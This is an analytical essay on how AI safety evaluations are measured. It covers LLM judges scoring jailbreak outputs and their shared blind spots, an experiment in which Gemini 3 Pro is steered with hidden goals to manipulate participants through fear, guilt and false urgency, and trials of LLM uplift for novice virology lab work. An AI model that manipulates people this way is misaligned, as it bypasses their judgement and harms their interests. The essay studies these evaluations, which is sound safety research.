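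*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) reports far worse results than these. Its researchers put 100 of HarmBench's harmful requests to four open-weight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, both directly and using four kinds of attack. The small, trained version of StrongREJECT scored every output, and people then labelled 6,642 of those it had scored above 0.5. The researchers labelled 2,370 of these, and paid raters who had passed a ten-question quiz labelled the other 4,272.

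Raters labelled each output from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a label of 3 (partial compliance) or higher counted as harmful. The researchers reviewed 90 assignments and agreed with 95% of the labels. Raters judged 1,437 outputs harmful and 5,205 harmless. The paper reverses the percentages, giving 78% harmful and 22% harmless, but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. Nearly four in five of the outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged were therefore false alarms by the raters' standard.

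The researchers then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and HarmBench's classifier. They used 2,746 of the labelled outputs, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs for each pairing of model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. Average accuracy was 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures). HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct requests and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma.

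Changing the judges' cut-offs would not have made them reliable. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a judge scores a random harmful output above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B's outputs, the area ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack.

Combining the four judges didn't help either. Their averaged scores had no clear correlation with the human ratings, and on some requests the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. Three of them were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on outputs that all the other judges got wrong. If their errors had been independent, each judge's accuracy on those outputs would have been about the same as its overall accuracy.

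Any procedure that sends people only the cases on which judges disagree can miss errors that the judges share. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026), five LLMs vote on whether a response is harmful, and people decide the 3–2 splits. People don't review the responses that four or five of the LLMs misjudge in the same way.

### Verification bias

The near-chance figures describe outputs that StrongREJECT had already flagged. Such a selection limits what the labels can show about any judge, as an invented example makes clear. Suppose a judge scores 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful:

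| | Judge flags | Judge clears |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless | 60 | 840 |

The judge is right on 930 outputs, so its accuracy is 93%. Its precision, the share of flagged outputs that are harmful, is 90 out of 150, or 60%. Its recall, the share of harmful outputs that it flags, is 90%.

If people label only the 150 flagged outputs, they can calculate precision but not recall. If the judge had missed 200 harmful outputs instead of 10, recall would be 31%, but the 150 labels would be the same. They can't calculate accuracy either, because they don't know how many of the cleared outputs are harmless. Statisticians use the term verification bias for the distortion that arises when people choose which cases to check based on the test's own results.

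*A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled only the outputs that the automated judge StrongREJECT had flagged, because most attempts to elicit harmful content fail. One of the attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request, and labelling the cleared outputs would have spent the budget on refusals that people and the judge both consider safe. This design finds false alarms efficiently, but it can't show how many dangerous answers StrongREJECT missed.

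StrongREJECT's precision of 22% is a real finding about this mixture of models and attacks, but it would not hold for every use of the judge. Let *p* be the share of all outputs that are harmful, *t* the chance that the judge flags a harmful one, and *f* the chance that it flags a harmless one. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{t\,p}{t\,p + f\,(1 - p)}$$

In the invented example, *t* is 0.9, *f* is about 0.067, and precision is 60%. With the same *t* and *f*, precision would be 22% if 2% of the outputs were harmful and 93% if half were. Low precision may therefore mean that the judge is poor, that real successes are rare, or both.

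### What the raters counted as harmful

The raters in this study assessed whether the model had intended to comply and how far it had complied, but not whether the content was correct. Malicious code that would never run, or instructions that would fail in practice, could still count as harmful, so the number of answers that would help an attacker could be well below 1,437.

This criterion also differs from StrongREJECT's. The raters would give a 2, which counts as harmless, to a reply that steers the user away from the request but includes some specific detail. StrongREJECT might give the same reply credit for the detail. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be differences in definition.

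Differences in definition probably can't explain most of the false alarms. The most common human rating was 1, the level for explicit refusals, so more than half of the 5,205 harmless outputs got that rating. A judge should give refusals a low score whether it measures compliance or useful content. Raters may also have given a 1 to some incoherent or off-topic replies, since the scale has no level for them, but those replies are no more dangerous than refusals.

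### How agreement near 90% can also be right

Other studies from 2026 report much higher agreement on samples that the judge did not select. In *DailySafe*, Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots notice hazards in everyday tasks, such as cutting salad vegetables on a board that has held raw chicken. Their judge, Claude Opus 5.5, matched manual assessments of safety on 269 of 300 randomly sampled conversations (89.7%) and of helpfulness on 88%. The high agreement on safety can't be explained by nearly all conversations having the same label, because the judge rated only about 57% of them safe on average across the 16 models tested.

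The task was easier than judging jailbreaks in at least one respect, because the judge received a note for each case describing the hazard and the right way to handle it. The published figures also came after people inspected the disagreements by hand, which would have raised agreement if anyone changed a label after seeing the judge's reasons.

*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) reports 95% agreement between people and an automated judge that decides whether a sentence in a model's reasoning recognises a harmful request and turns away from it. This task differs from scoring dangerous answers, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the same judge would score them.

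The closest match to the near-chance result is Mu's test, because it used the same HarmBench classifier on jailbreak replies and found it 88.3% accurate. Both results can be right. Returning to the invented example, suppose a second judge scores the same 1,000 outputs and shares many of the first judge's weaknesses:

| Outputs | Number | Second judge is right on |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged by the first judge | 90 | 81 |
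| Harmless, flagged by the first judge | 60 | 10 |
| Harmful, cleared by the first judge | 10 | 5 |
| Harmless, cleared by the first judge | 840 | 830 |

The second judge is right on 926 of the 1,000 outputs, or 93%. On a balanced sample of 60 harmful and 60 harmless outputs that the first judge flagged, it would be right on about 54 of the harmful outputs and 10 of the harmless ones, or 53%. Accuracy falls because the sample excludes the 840 harmless outputs that are easy for both judges and keeps the 60 that the first judge wrongly flagged.

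The drop occurs only because the two judges share errors. If the second judge's mistakes were unrelated to the first's, it would be right on about 90% of the balanced sample. The results in *A Coin Flip for Safety* are therefore good evidence that safety judges share weaknesses. An ordinary validation sample contains too few hard cases to reveal them. The results don't support the paper's broader claim that judges do little better than chance in adversarial safety evaluations, because those evaluations also include all the outputs that StrongREJECT did not flag.

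The most relevant measure depends on how the judge is used. A researcher who reports how often an attack succeeds is counting flagged outputs, so the report's accuracy depends on how often the judge is right about those outputs, which 93% overall accuracy does not guarantee. A developer who uses the judge to block dangerous replies also needs to know how many it misses, which neither the coin-toss result nor overall accuracy shows.

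The researchers propose a benchmark of the 41 requests on which judges are most accurate, which raises the judges' average accuracy to 70%. Part of that gain is probably luck, because they chose the requests using the same labels they used to measure the improvement. Dropping the other 59 requests also changes what the benchmark covers. If subtle propaganda is harder to judge than explicit violence, as the researchers suggest it may be, a benchmark made of easy cases will be less informative about propaganda.

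### Correcting a success rate by precision

When a judge raises many false alarms, researchers can multiply the reported success rate by the judge's precision. In the invented example, the first judge flags 15% of outputs, and 60% of those are harmful, so the corrected rate is 9%. The correction can change which attack looks strongest. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction.

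The true rate in the example is 10%, because the correction leaves out the harmful outputs that the judge cleared. If *q* is the share of outputs that the judge flags, *π* its precision, and *m* the share of cleared outputs that are harmful, the true rate is

$$p = q\,\pi + (1 - q)\,m$$

Multiplying by precision gives only the first term, so the corrected rate is a lower bound. The second term is small when the judge rarely misses harmful outputs, but it can be larger than the first. For the models that Kumar and colleagues trained with their new method, multiplying by precision alone would give about 10%, less than half the likely rate of 22%. Estimating *m* requires human labels for a random sample of the outputs the judge cleared.

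Precision also has to be measured on the same kind of output as the success rate, because it changes with the share of outputs that are harmful. Using precision from a weak attack will make the corrected success rate for a strong one too low. The 2026 dataset has at least 105 labels for each pairing of attack and model, which is enough for a rough correction. At a precision of 22%, 105 labels give a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. The labels directly measure precision only for StrongREJECT, because people never saw the outputs that other judges flagged and StrongREJECT did not.

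Many studies count requests instead of responses. They treat a request as broken if the judge flags any of the answers to it, which gives false alarms many chances to occur. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers. Nguyen and colleagues collected 100 answers from Llama 2 to each of 50 requests. The model complied at least once with 100% of the requests according to the keyword search, 80% according to the trained classifier, 50% according to the LLM with StrongREJECT's instructions, and about 42% according to one researcher's informal reading.

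Multiplying a rate per request by a precision per response can overcorrect, because a request with several flagged answers is more likely to have produced a real success than a request with one. If each flagged answer has an independent chance *π* of being harmful, the probability that at least one of *N* is harmful is

$$1 - (1 - \pi)^N$$

If 22% of flagged answers are truly harmful and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one flagged answer is harmful is 22% with one flagged answer and 92% with ten. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. But the 92% is too high if false alarms cluster on certain requests, which they probably do, because the judges' accuracy varied widely between requests. If something about a request misleads the judge, all ten flagged answers may be harmless,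 and a person would have to read some of them to find out.

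## What if the metric counts a model's behaviour and people show its effect?

An LLM judge and a chemist who assess a dangerous answer both read the same text, whereas an experiment with participants measures what people believe or do after using the system. A model might try to manipulate people often but seldom succeed, or persuade many of them with few attempts. An automated count of its manipulative remarks would then predict the experimental results poorly, even if both measurements were accurate.

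In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured both the behaviour of one model, Gemini 3 Pro, and its effect on people. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, which makes the model. They ran nine experiments with a total of 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India.

### Process harm and outcome harm

The study defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting facts. Rational persuasion offers evidence that the person can examine and reject. Process harm is the wrong of bypassing someone's judgement, whether or not the attempt works. For example, a salesman who invents a deadline does process harm even if the customer walks away. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does and the change is bad for them.

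The researchers measured how often the model used manipulative cues (its propensity to manipulate) as a proxy for process harm, and how much it changed beliefs and behaviour (its efficacy) as a proxy for outcome harm.

Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions. In the explicit steering condition, participants chatted with a model that had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side and instructions to use manipulative cues. In the non-explicit steering condition, the model had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and its prompt told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. In the control condition, participants read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to the model. Conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion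 again and had two chances to act on it.

| Domain | Opinion | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support for a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition | Sign a petition | Donate part of a bonus |
| Finance | How to divide an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one | Consult a financial adviser | Stake a bonus on the chosen split |
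| Health | Which of two food supplements is better | Consult a health adviser | Give up part of a bonus for a trial supply |

The charities, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if the participant started out neutral or leaning the intended way and moved at least half of the remaining distance towards that end of the scale. They counted it as flipped if the participant started on the opposite side of the midpoint and crossed it.

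To measure propensity, an LLM judge checked each of the model's responses for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user, casting doubt on the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. The propensity score is the share of responses with at least one cue.

### How the researchers checked the judge

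The validation data consisted of 499 model turns from 271 conversations, some with simulated users and some from earlier versions of the experiments. Crowd workers supplied 5,401 annotations of particular cues in particular turns, and experts and team members added more.

The judge was 94.8% accurate on clear examples and counterexamples labelled by two to five professors. It was 57.3% accurate on a harder set of up to 100 responses per cue that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Two people labelled each response in the harder set.

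Neither figure estimates the judge's accuracy on ordinary conversation, because the first set leaves out borderline responses and the second suffers from verification bias. The human labels in the harder set are also doubtful. When experts reviewed a small sample of it, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.15 with the judge and −0.05 with the lay raters. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the judge has captured a more stable concept of manipulation than lay people have. They may be right, but 0.15 is also very low, so nobody has dependable labels for the borderline cases.

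The judge can still be good enough to compare two conditions, provided that its errors fall evenly on both.

The team counted cues only in the public policy conversations because it had validated the judge only on those. This was a sensible precaution, but it left the study with no cue counts for finance or health.

### More cues, similar outcomes

The table gives the results for public policy. The percentages for outcomes come from the published counts.

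| | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a manipulative cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | – |
| Belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Signed the petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |

Explicit steering more than tripled the rate of manipulative cues, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two steering conditions. Both versions of the model changed more beliefs and got more signatures than the cards did.

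In finance, explicit steering strengthened the beliefs of 49% of the participants who could show that change, compared with 42% under non-explicit steering. In health, the figures were 59% and 50% for strengthened beliefs, and 55% and 41% for flipped beliefs. The other nine of the twelve comparisons showed no significant difference. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that propensity does not consistently predict efficacy, and that evaluators should measure the two separately.

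The recommendation is sound, but the evidence that cues and outcomes are unrelated is weaker than it looks. The three significant differences are all in domains where nobody counted cues, so the study can't show whether manipulative remarks caused them. The explicitly steered model also had the higher success rate in all twelve comparisons, though sometimes by less than a percentage point. For flipped beliefs about public policy, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +10 points, so explicit steering could have flipped the beliefs of up to one more person in ten without the study detecting it.

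Manipulative cues also appear under non-explicit steering. If cues were spread randomly across responses, 37% of five-response conversations under non-explicit steering would contain at least one, compared with 84% under explicit steering. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures.

Efficacy depends on the comparison as well as on the model. In finance, the odds of strengthening a belief were 4.76 times as high with explicit steering as with the cards, but in health they were only 1.04 times as high. Yet explicit steering strengthened the beliefs of a larger share of people in health. The ratios differ because the cards alone strengthened 58% of beliefs in health and 17% in finance. The researchers presented the health cards as reviews from a focus group, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards.

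Effects on beliefs and on commitments could also differ. In public policy and health, participants in India strengthened their beliefs less often than those in the UK and the US, but were more willing to commit in principle and with money.

Simulated users would have led to a higher estimate of propensity. In conversations between the model and an LLM playing the participant, the judge found cues in 64.5% of explicitly steered responses and 22.3% of the others, more than twice the rates with real people. The researchers attribute the increase to differences in how simulated and real participants behave. They could also prompt the model more aggressively because no real person would read the replies.

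### Which cues went with changed beliefs

Akbulut and colleagues also correlated the presence of each common cue in a conversation with the participant's outcomes. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in belief and behaviour, while maligning an out-group and casting doubt on the user's surroundings correlated with more change in belief. These results are from the corrected version of the paper, which the team issued after finding an error in how it had filtered the data.

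These results don't show that appeals to fear are ineffective, because the researchers randomly assigned the steering but not the individual cues. The model may have turned to fear when someone was already resisting. Suppose half of the participants are open-minded and half are stubborn. Without an appeal to fear, 60% of the open-minded people and 20% of the stubborn ones change their minds, and an appeal to fear raises each figure by five percentage points. If the model tries fear on 20% of the open-minded people and 60% of the stubborn ones, 35% of the people who receive an appeal to fear change their minds, compared with 47% of everyone else, even though fear makes people in both groups more likely to change.

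The topic could be similarly misleading, because some policies may both prompt talk of dangerous outsiders and be easier to argue for. Randomly instructing the model to use or avoid one cue at a time would remove both problems.

The researchers did not correct these correlations for multiple tests. Eight cues and four outcomes allow up to 32 correlations, and one or two would be significant by chance at the usual threshold. The judge's errors also matter more here than in the comparison of conditions, because even random errors weaken a correlation.

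The outcome measure includes persuasion without manipulation. A participant who changes sides after hearing a good argument counts the same as one who does so because the model frightened them, which is why the paper calls the measure persuasive efficacy. A model in conversation also has honest advantages over a card, such as being able to answer objections. Comparing the steering conditions therefore gives a better estimate of what manipulation adds than comparing the model with the cards.

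A changed belief is also not the same as outcome harm. The researchers randomly chose which side the model would argue for, and supporting a facial recognition policy does not in itself harm the supporter. The bonuses were worth a few dollars at most, and people might be easier to sway when so little depends on their answer. They might also be harder to sway than someone who has confided in a chatbot for months.

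*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), an experiment with 120 people, found that cues appealing to authority had the strongest effect and the slowest recovery. The eight cues in the Google DeepMind study don't include authority, so a model that relied on it could have a low propensity score and still have a large effect.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), manipulation ratings and outcomes moved in the same direction. An LLM judge scored hidden manipulation higher in the conditions designed to contain it, and the odds of shifting towards a harmful belief were twice as high when the model had a harmful incentive. But a model with a different incentive argues for a different conclusion, so the higher odds may reflect what the model argued for rather than how manipulatively it argued. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.57 with human ratings, but the reported significance level implies that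 this comparison used fewer than 20 conversations, too few to distinguish a weak judge from a good one.

If later experiments confirmed that manipulative cues rarely change minds, the cue count would still measure process harm. It would only be unsuitable as a proxy for effects on people, which some legal definitions of manipulation require.

### Biology tests and laboratory work

Developers also use automated tests to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. On one of these, the Virology Capabilities Test, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems in their own specialities. The test measures what the model knows, but the harm depends on what a person can do with that knowledge.

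*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how access to LLMs affects novices' laboratory work. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The tasks modelled the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus standing in for a dangerous one. Of the participants, 76 were chosen at random to use the internet without LLMs. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

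The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the people with LLMs (5.2%) and five of the people without them (6.6%) completed all three.

With only nine successes, the trial can't rule out that LLMs helped. The success rate with LLMs was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If two more people in the LLM group had succeeded, that group would have been ahead. The researchers calculate that if LLMs doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

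The trial is more informative in absolute terms, because by a standard calculation its results make an increase of more than about seven percentage points unlikely. Hong and colleagues had planned for an increase from 18.8% to 40.4%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had collected predictions from 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and forecasters with strong records. The median forecast was 12% without LLMs and 27% with them. The trial's results count against both of these increases.

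Measures of partial progress suggest a modest benefit. The researchers tracked 22 stages, and more people with LLMs than without reached all but one of them. Of the people with LLMs, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome.

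A test score and the trial's result can differ and both be right, because the trial also depends on whether a novice can ask a useful question, recognise a wrong answer and then carry out the procedure by hand. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied the on-screen steps in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave eight sets of biology problems to 57 novices, some with LLMs and some with only the internet.

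LLMs raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with LLMs did better than experts without them, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

The models often did even better on their own. On a molecular biology test, they scored 0.49 alone, while novices who could consult them scored 0.25. Much of the models' knowledge was therefore lost before any lab work began.

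Laboratory work seems to reduce the benefit further. The odds ratio for completing the core laboratory tasks was about 0.78, compared with 4.16 for on-screen tasks. Both studies used models from about the same period, so newer models don't explain the gap. Even with so few successes in the laboratory, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also suggests that LLMs may help novices much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The comparison is rough because the studies used different tasks and kinds of participant.

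The laboratory trial's records suggest some explanations. Models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, which a novice may not recognise as wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because videos can show healthy cells or sterile technique. Many participants also used the models sparingly, and 40% of the LLM group never uploaded a picture. But those who used LLMs more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so more practice with the same models might not have helped much.

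The automated scores therefore remain good evidence of a model's knowledge, but they are poor evidence of how much it would help an untrained person in a laboratory. The trial provides little evidence of how much a model would help a trained person, who could spot its mistakes.

### The case for measuring uplift in people

Uplift is how much a system increases what people can do beyond what existing tools already allow. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that it should be a core measure of AI safety, because even studies that involve people usually employ them to judge answers and seldom ask what they could do with them. The paper defines uplift as a ratio:

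$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with the model}}{\text{performance of people without it}}$$

The paper recommends testing people alone, the model alone and the two together. Testing the model alone shows whether people improve on its answers or fail to get some of the information it can provide. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Zhang and colleagues' novices scored 0.277 with LLMs and 0.051 without, so *U* was 5.4. In the laboratory trial, *U* was 0.79.

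If nobody succeeds without the model, *U* is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. But when successes are rare, one lucky participant could trigger that warning, so the ratio needs a confidence interval or the raw counts beside it.

They also object to treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. They say researchers should decide beforehand on the smallest uplift that would worry them, then run an equivalence test, which supports a claim of safety only if the plausible range of results stays within that limit. The paper gives a fivefold uplift as an example. The laboratory trial's upper limit of 2.62 would meet that standard but not a twofold one. They also recommend that trials have a 95% chance of detecting an effect. To detect a doubling from 6.6%, a trial would then need about 1,050 people, almost seven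 times as many as took part in this one.

Most uplift studies have been far smaller than the laboratory trial. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier laboratory studies with 8 and 10 participants. Studies that small can detect only very large effects.

Direct measurement can still change people's minds where test scores have not. The virologists in the forecasting study had expected 30% of novices to succeed without LLMs and 40% with them. Of the 65 forecasters who responded again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak and nine raised it. The median estimate for 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

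Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon or let a chatbot talk them out of their savings, so these studies use safer tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. Because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, their results don't show whether a novice could equip a laboratory and complete the whole process alone. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that, before relying on a safe task, researchers test whether performance on it predicts performance on other, similar tasks. They would still have to infer performance on the dangerous task itself.

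The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to a post by one of its senior authors, published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The senior author puts the cost of LAB-Bench, a set of automated biology tests, at $2.9 million, and so considers the need for skilled staff a greater obstacle than money. Developers typically have days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and the models it tested are now well behind the leading ones.

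Developers under this pressure run smaller trials. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus with help from either an early version of the company's Beam model or Kimi K3, an existing model. The researchers scored the plans against 14 elements that a successful procedure should contain, but nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and the results were not statistically significant. Because every novice had help from a model, such a trial can estimate what Beam adds to a model people already have, but not what either model adds to an internet search.

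The METR post suggests running a large trial about twice a year, with several models at once, and using the results to check the automated tests that developers run on each release in between. This could work for a model whose safeguards the developer can tighten after a worrying result, but it offers little protection for a release the developer can't take back, such as a model whose weights anyone can download.

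## Is a disagreement an error or a different component of harm?

In the manipulation experiments, Google DeepMind's researchers decided in advance to measure manipulative cues and changed beliefs separately, so they could explain why the two did not vary together. More often, a developer finds that an automated metric and human raters disagree about the same replies. If the metric is wrong, the developer should repair or replace it. If the metric and the raters respond to different components of harm, both scores may be accurate, and discarding one would lose information.

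The following checks, in this order, help to tell these cases apart:

1. Measure the reliability of the metric and of the human ratings.
2. Have people rate each component of harm separately, without seeing the metric's scores.
3. Regress the overall human rating and the metric on those component ratings.
4. Look for groups of outputs where the metric is consistently higher or lower than the human rating.
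5. Bring in a third method, such as deliberate edits to the outputs or a record of what the system did.

### Two components that usually occur together

Consider an invented example in which a reply to a dangerous request has two components. Compliance, *C*, is how fully the reply goes along with the request, and usability, *U*, is how much it would help someone carry it out. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The human rating *H* depends mainly on usability, and the metric *M* mainly on compliance:

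$$H = 0.3C + 0.7U + E_H, \qquad M = 0.8C + 0.1U + E_M$$

The random errors *E* are just large enough to give each score a variance of 1 in the developer's validation sample. If *ρ* is the correlation between compliance and usability in that sample, the metric and the human rating correlate at

$$r_{MH} = (0.8)(0.3) + (0.1)(0.7) + \rho\,[(0.8)(0.7) + (0.1)(0.3)] = 0.31 + 0.59\rho$$

Suppose the models in the sample mostly either refuse or give working instructions, so that compliance and usability are correlated. If *ρ* is 0.8, the metric correlates with the human rating at 0.78, and many developers would accept it.

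New models are then released that agree to most requests but often answer with padding, so compliance no longer predicts usability. With *ρ* at 0, the covariance between the two scores falls to 0.31. Their correlation falls only to 0.41 because both scores now vary less. It would fall to 0.31 only if random error grew enough to bring both variances back to 1. The unchanged metric now accounts for 17% of the variance in human ratings, down from 61%.

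*HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nearly 20 metrics on more than 3,500 pairs of harmful prompts and replies. Each prompt had several harmful replies and eight harmless ones, which were safe, irrelevant or useless, and a good metric would score the harmful ones higher. LLM judges tended to overrate useless replies that merely agreed to help, even when their instructions said to treat such replies as harmless. Two old measures of word overlap, ROUGE and METEOR, did better than the LLM judges, but they had the advantage of comparing each reply with a harmful answer that the researchers had prepared. Developers seldom have such an answer for every request.

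### Reliability of both scores

Random error is the easiest explanation to test. If all the error in the invented example is random, repeated measurements of the validation sample will give a reliability of 0.92 for the human rating and 0.78 for the metric. Correcting for that error raises the correlation between the two scores from 0.78 to 0.93. A developer would conclude that the scores measure nearly the same thing, and for the models in that sample they are almost interchangeable. For the new models, the corrected correlation is only 0.50, so random error explains little of the disagreement.

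Random error can explain disagreement about individual outputs without explaining a consistent difference. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared an LLM judge with one human rater on 20 pairs of computer programs. Each pair contained raw output from a decompiler, which reconstructs source code from a compiled program, and an LLM's tidied version of that output. On single items, the judge's scores differed from the rater's about as much as the rater's differed from their own earlier scores. But the gap between raw and tidied code was 2.8 times as large in the judge's scores as in the rater's, and larger in 17 of the 20 pairs. The paper calls this a divergence rather than a judge error because nobody had validated either set of scores.

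People and LLMs often seem to struggle with different outputs, so their disagreements may not arise simply because some outputs are hard to rate. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) used a statistical model of ratings of text summaries to estimate how hard each summary was to judge, after allowing for its quality and for strict or lenient raters. The human and LLM estimates of difficulty correlated at only 0.28, and at 0.22 without the raters who fitted the model poorly. LLMs had relatively more trouble judging consistency, and people had more trouble with coherence. Noise in the difficulty estimates would also weaken the correlation, but it would not by itself produce opposite patterns for the two qualities.

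### Separate and blind component ratings

People should rate compliance and usability in separate tasks, to limit any halo effect, and without seeing the metric's scores. Other people should rate overall harm. If one person gives all three ratings, a careless reading of a reply will affect both the predictors and the outcome in the later regression and make the components look more influential than they are.

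The sample should also include replies that are high on one component of harm and low on another, such as those that agree eagerly but give no useful information, or that refuse and then supply the details. A random sample may contain very few of these. A developer can write or generate more, as Yang and colleagues did, but should exclude these additions when estimating how often the metric is right in normal use.

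A metric's name is a poor guide to which component it measures. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five LLMs write one-sentence interpretations of interviews with mathematics teachers. An LLM judge scored the interpretations, and people rated 60 of them for accuracy, nuance and coherence. Across the five models, the judge's coherence score correlated at 0.63 with human ratings of accuracy and 0.67 with ratings of nuance, but at only 0.36 with ratings of coherence. Human coherence ratings correlated at 0.90 with both the judge's faithfulness score and its correctness score. Five models are too few to put much trust in any of these figures, and the judge gave 59 of the 60 interpretations full marks for coherence. Even so, the results are a good reason to compare every metric with every component, not only the one that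 shares its name.

### Regression on the components

Regressing a score on the component ratings estimates each component's weight in that score. In the invented example, the developer would find weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 for the human rating and 0.8 and 0.1 for the metric. The developer could estimate these weights even from the validation sample, and so see that the metric depends on compliance before any new models arrive. The estimates are less precise when the components correlate. With 200 replies, the margin of error on the metric's weights is about ±0.11, compared with ±0.07 if the components were uncorrelated.

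Unreliable component ratings are a more serious problem. Suppose the raters measure compliance perfectly but their usability ratings have a reliability of 0.6. The regression would then estimate the weights in the overall human rating as about 0.66 for compliance and 0.32 for usability, which reverses their true order. Because the two components correlate, the regression attributes to compliance the part of usability's effect that the noisy ratings miss. Averaging the ratings of several raters reduces the problem.

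The regression should also include features that have nothing to do with harm, such as the reply's length or whether it contains an apology. If the metric is higher than the human rating mainly on compliant replies, the two scores probably weight the components of harm differently. If it is higher mainly on long replies, one of the scores probably has a length bias.

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, offer a formal version of this test. They model an LLM judge's underlying score *Z*_M as

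$$Z_M = \beta Z_H + \gamma_1 X_1 + \gamma_2 X_2 + \dots$$

where *Z*_H is the underlying human score and each *X* is a feature of the reply. They then test whether each *γ* differs from zero. With compliance as the only feature, the invented example gives a *β* of 0.14 and a *γ* of 0.76. Among replies that people consider equally harmful, the more compliant ones therefore get much higher scores from the metric. Maia Polo and colleagues point out that such a difference may come from a bias in the judge, a bias in the people, or neither.

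The regression will leave some of the metric's variance unexplained. If most of that variance is stable across repeated runs, something missing from the list of components and features is affecting the score.

### Groups of outputs with a consistent gap

We can use the weights to predict where the two scores will differ. The table gives the expected scores for the invented example, in standard deviations from the average.

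| Reply | Compliance | Usability | Metric | Human rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full working instructions | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Eager but empty answer | 1 | −1 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 1.1 |
| Refusal that gives the details anyway | −1 | 1 | −0.7 | 0.4 | −1.1 |
| Plain refusal | −1 | −1 | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.1 |

If the two middle groups are equally common, their gaps cancel out, and the average difference between the metric and the human rating could be zero even though both groups get badly wrong scores, so a developer has to look at the groups separately.

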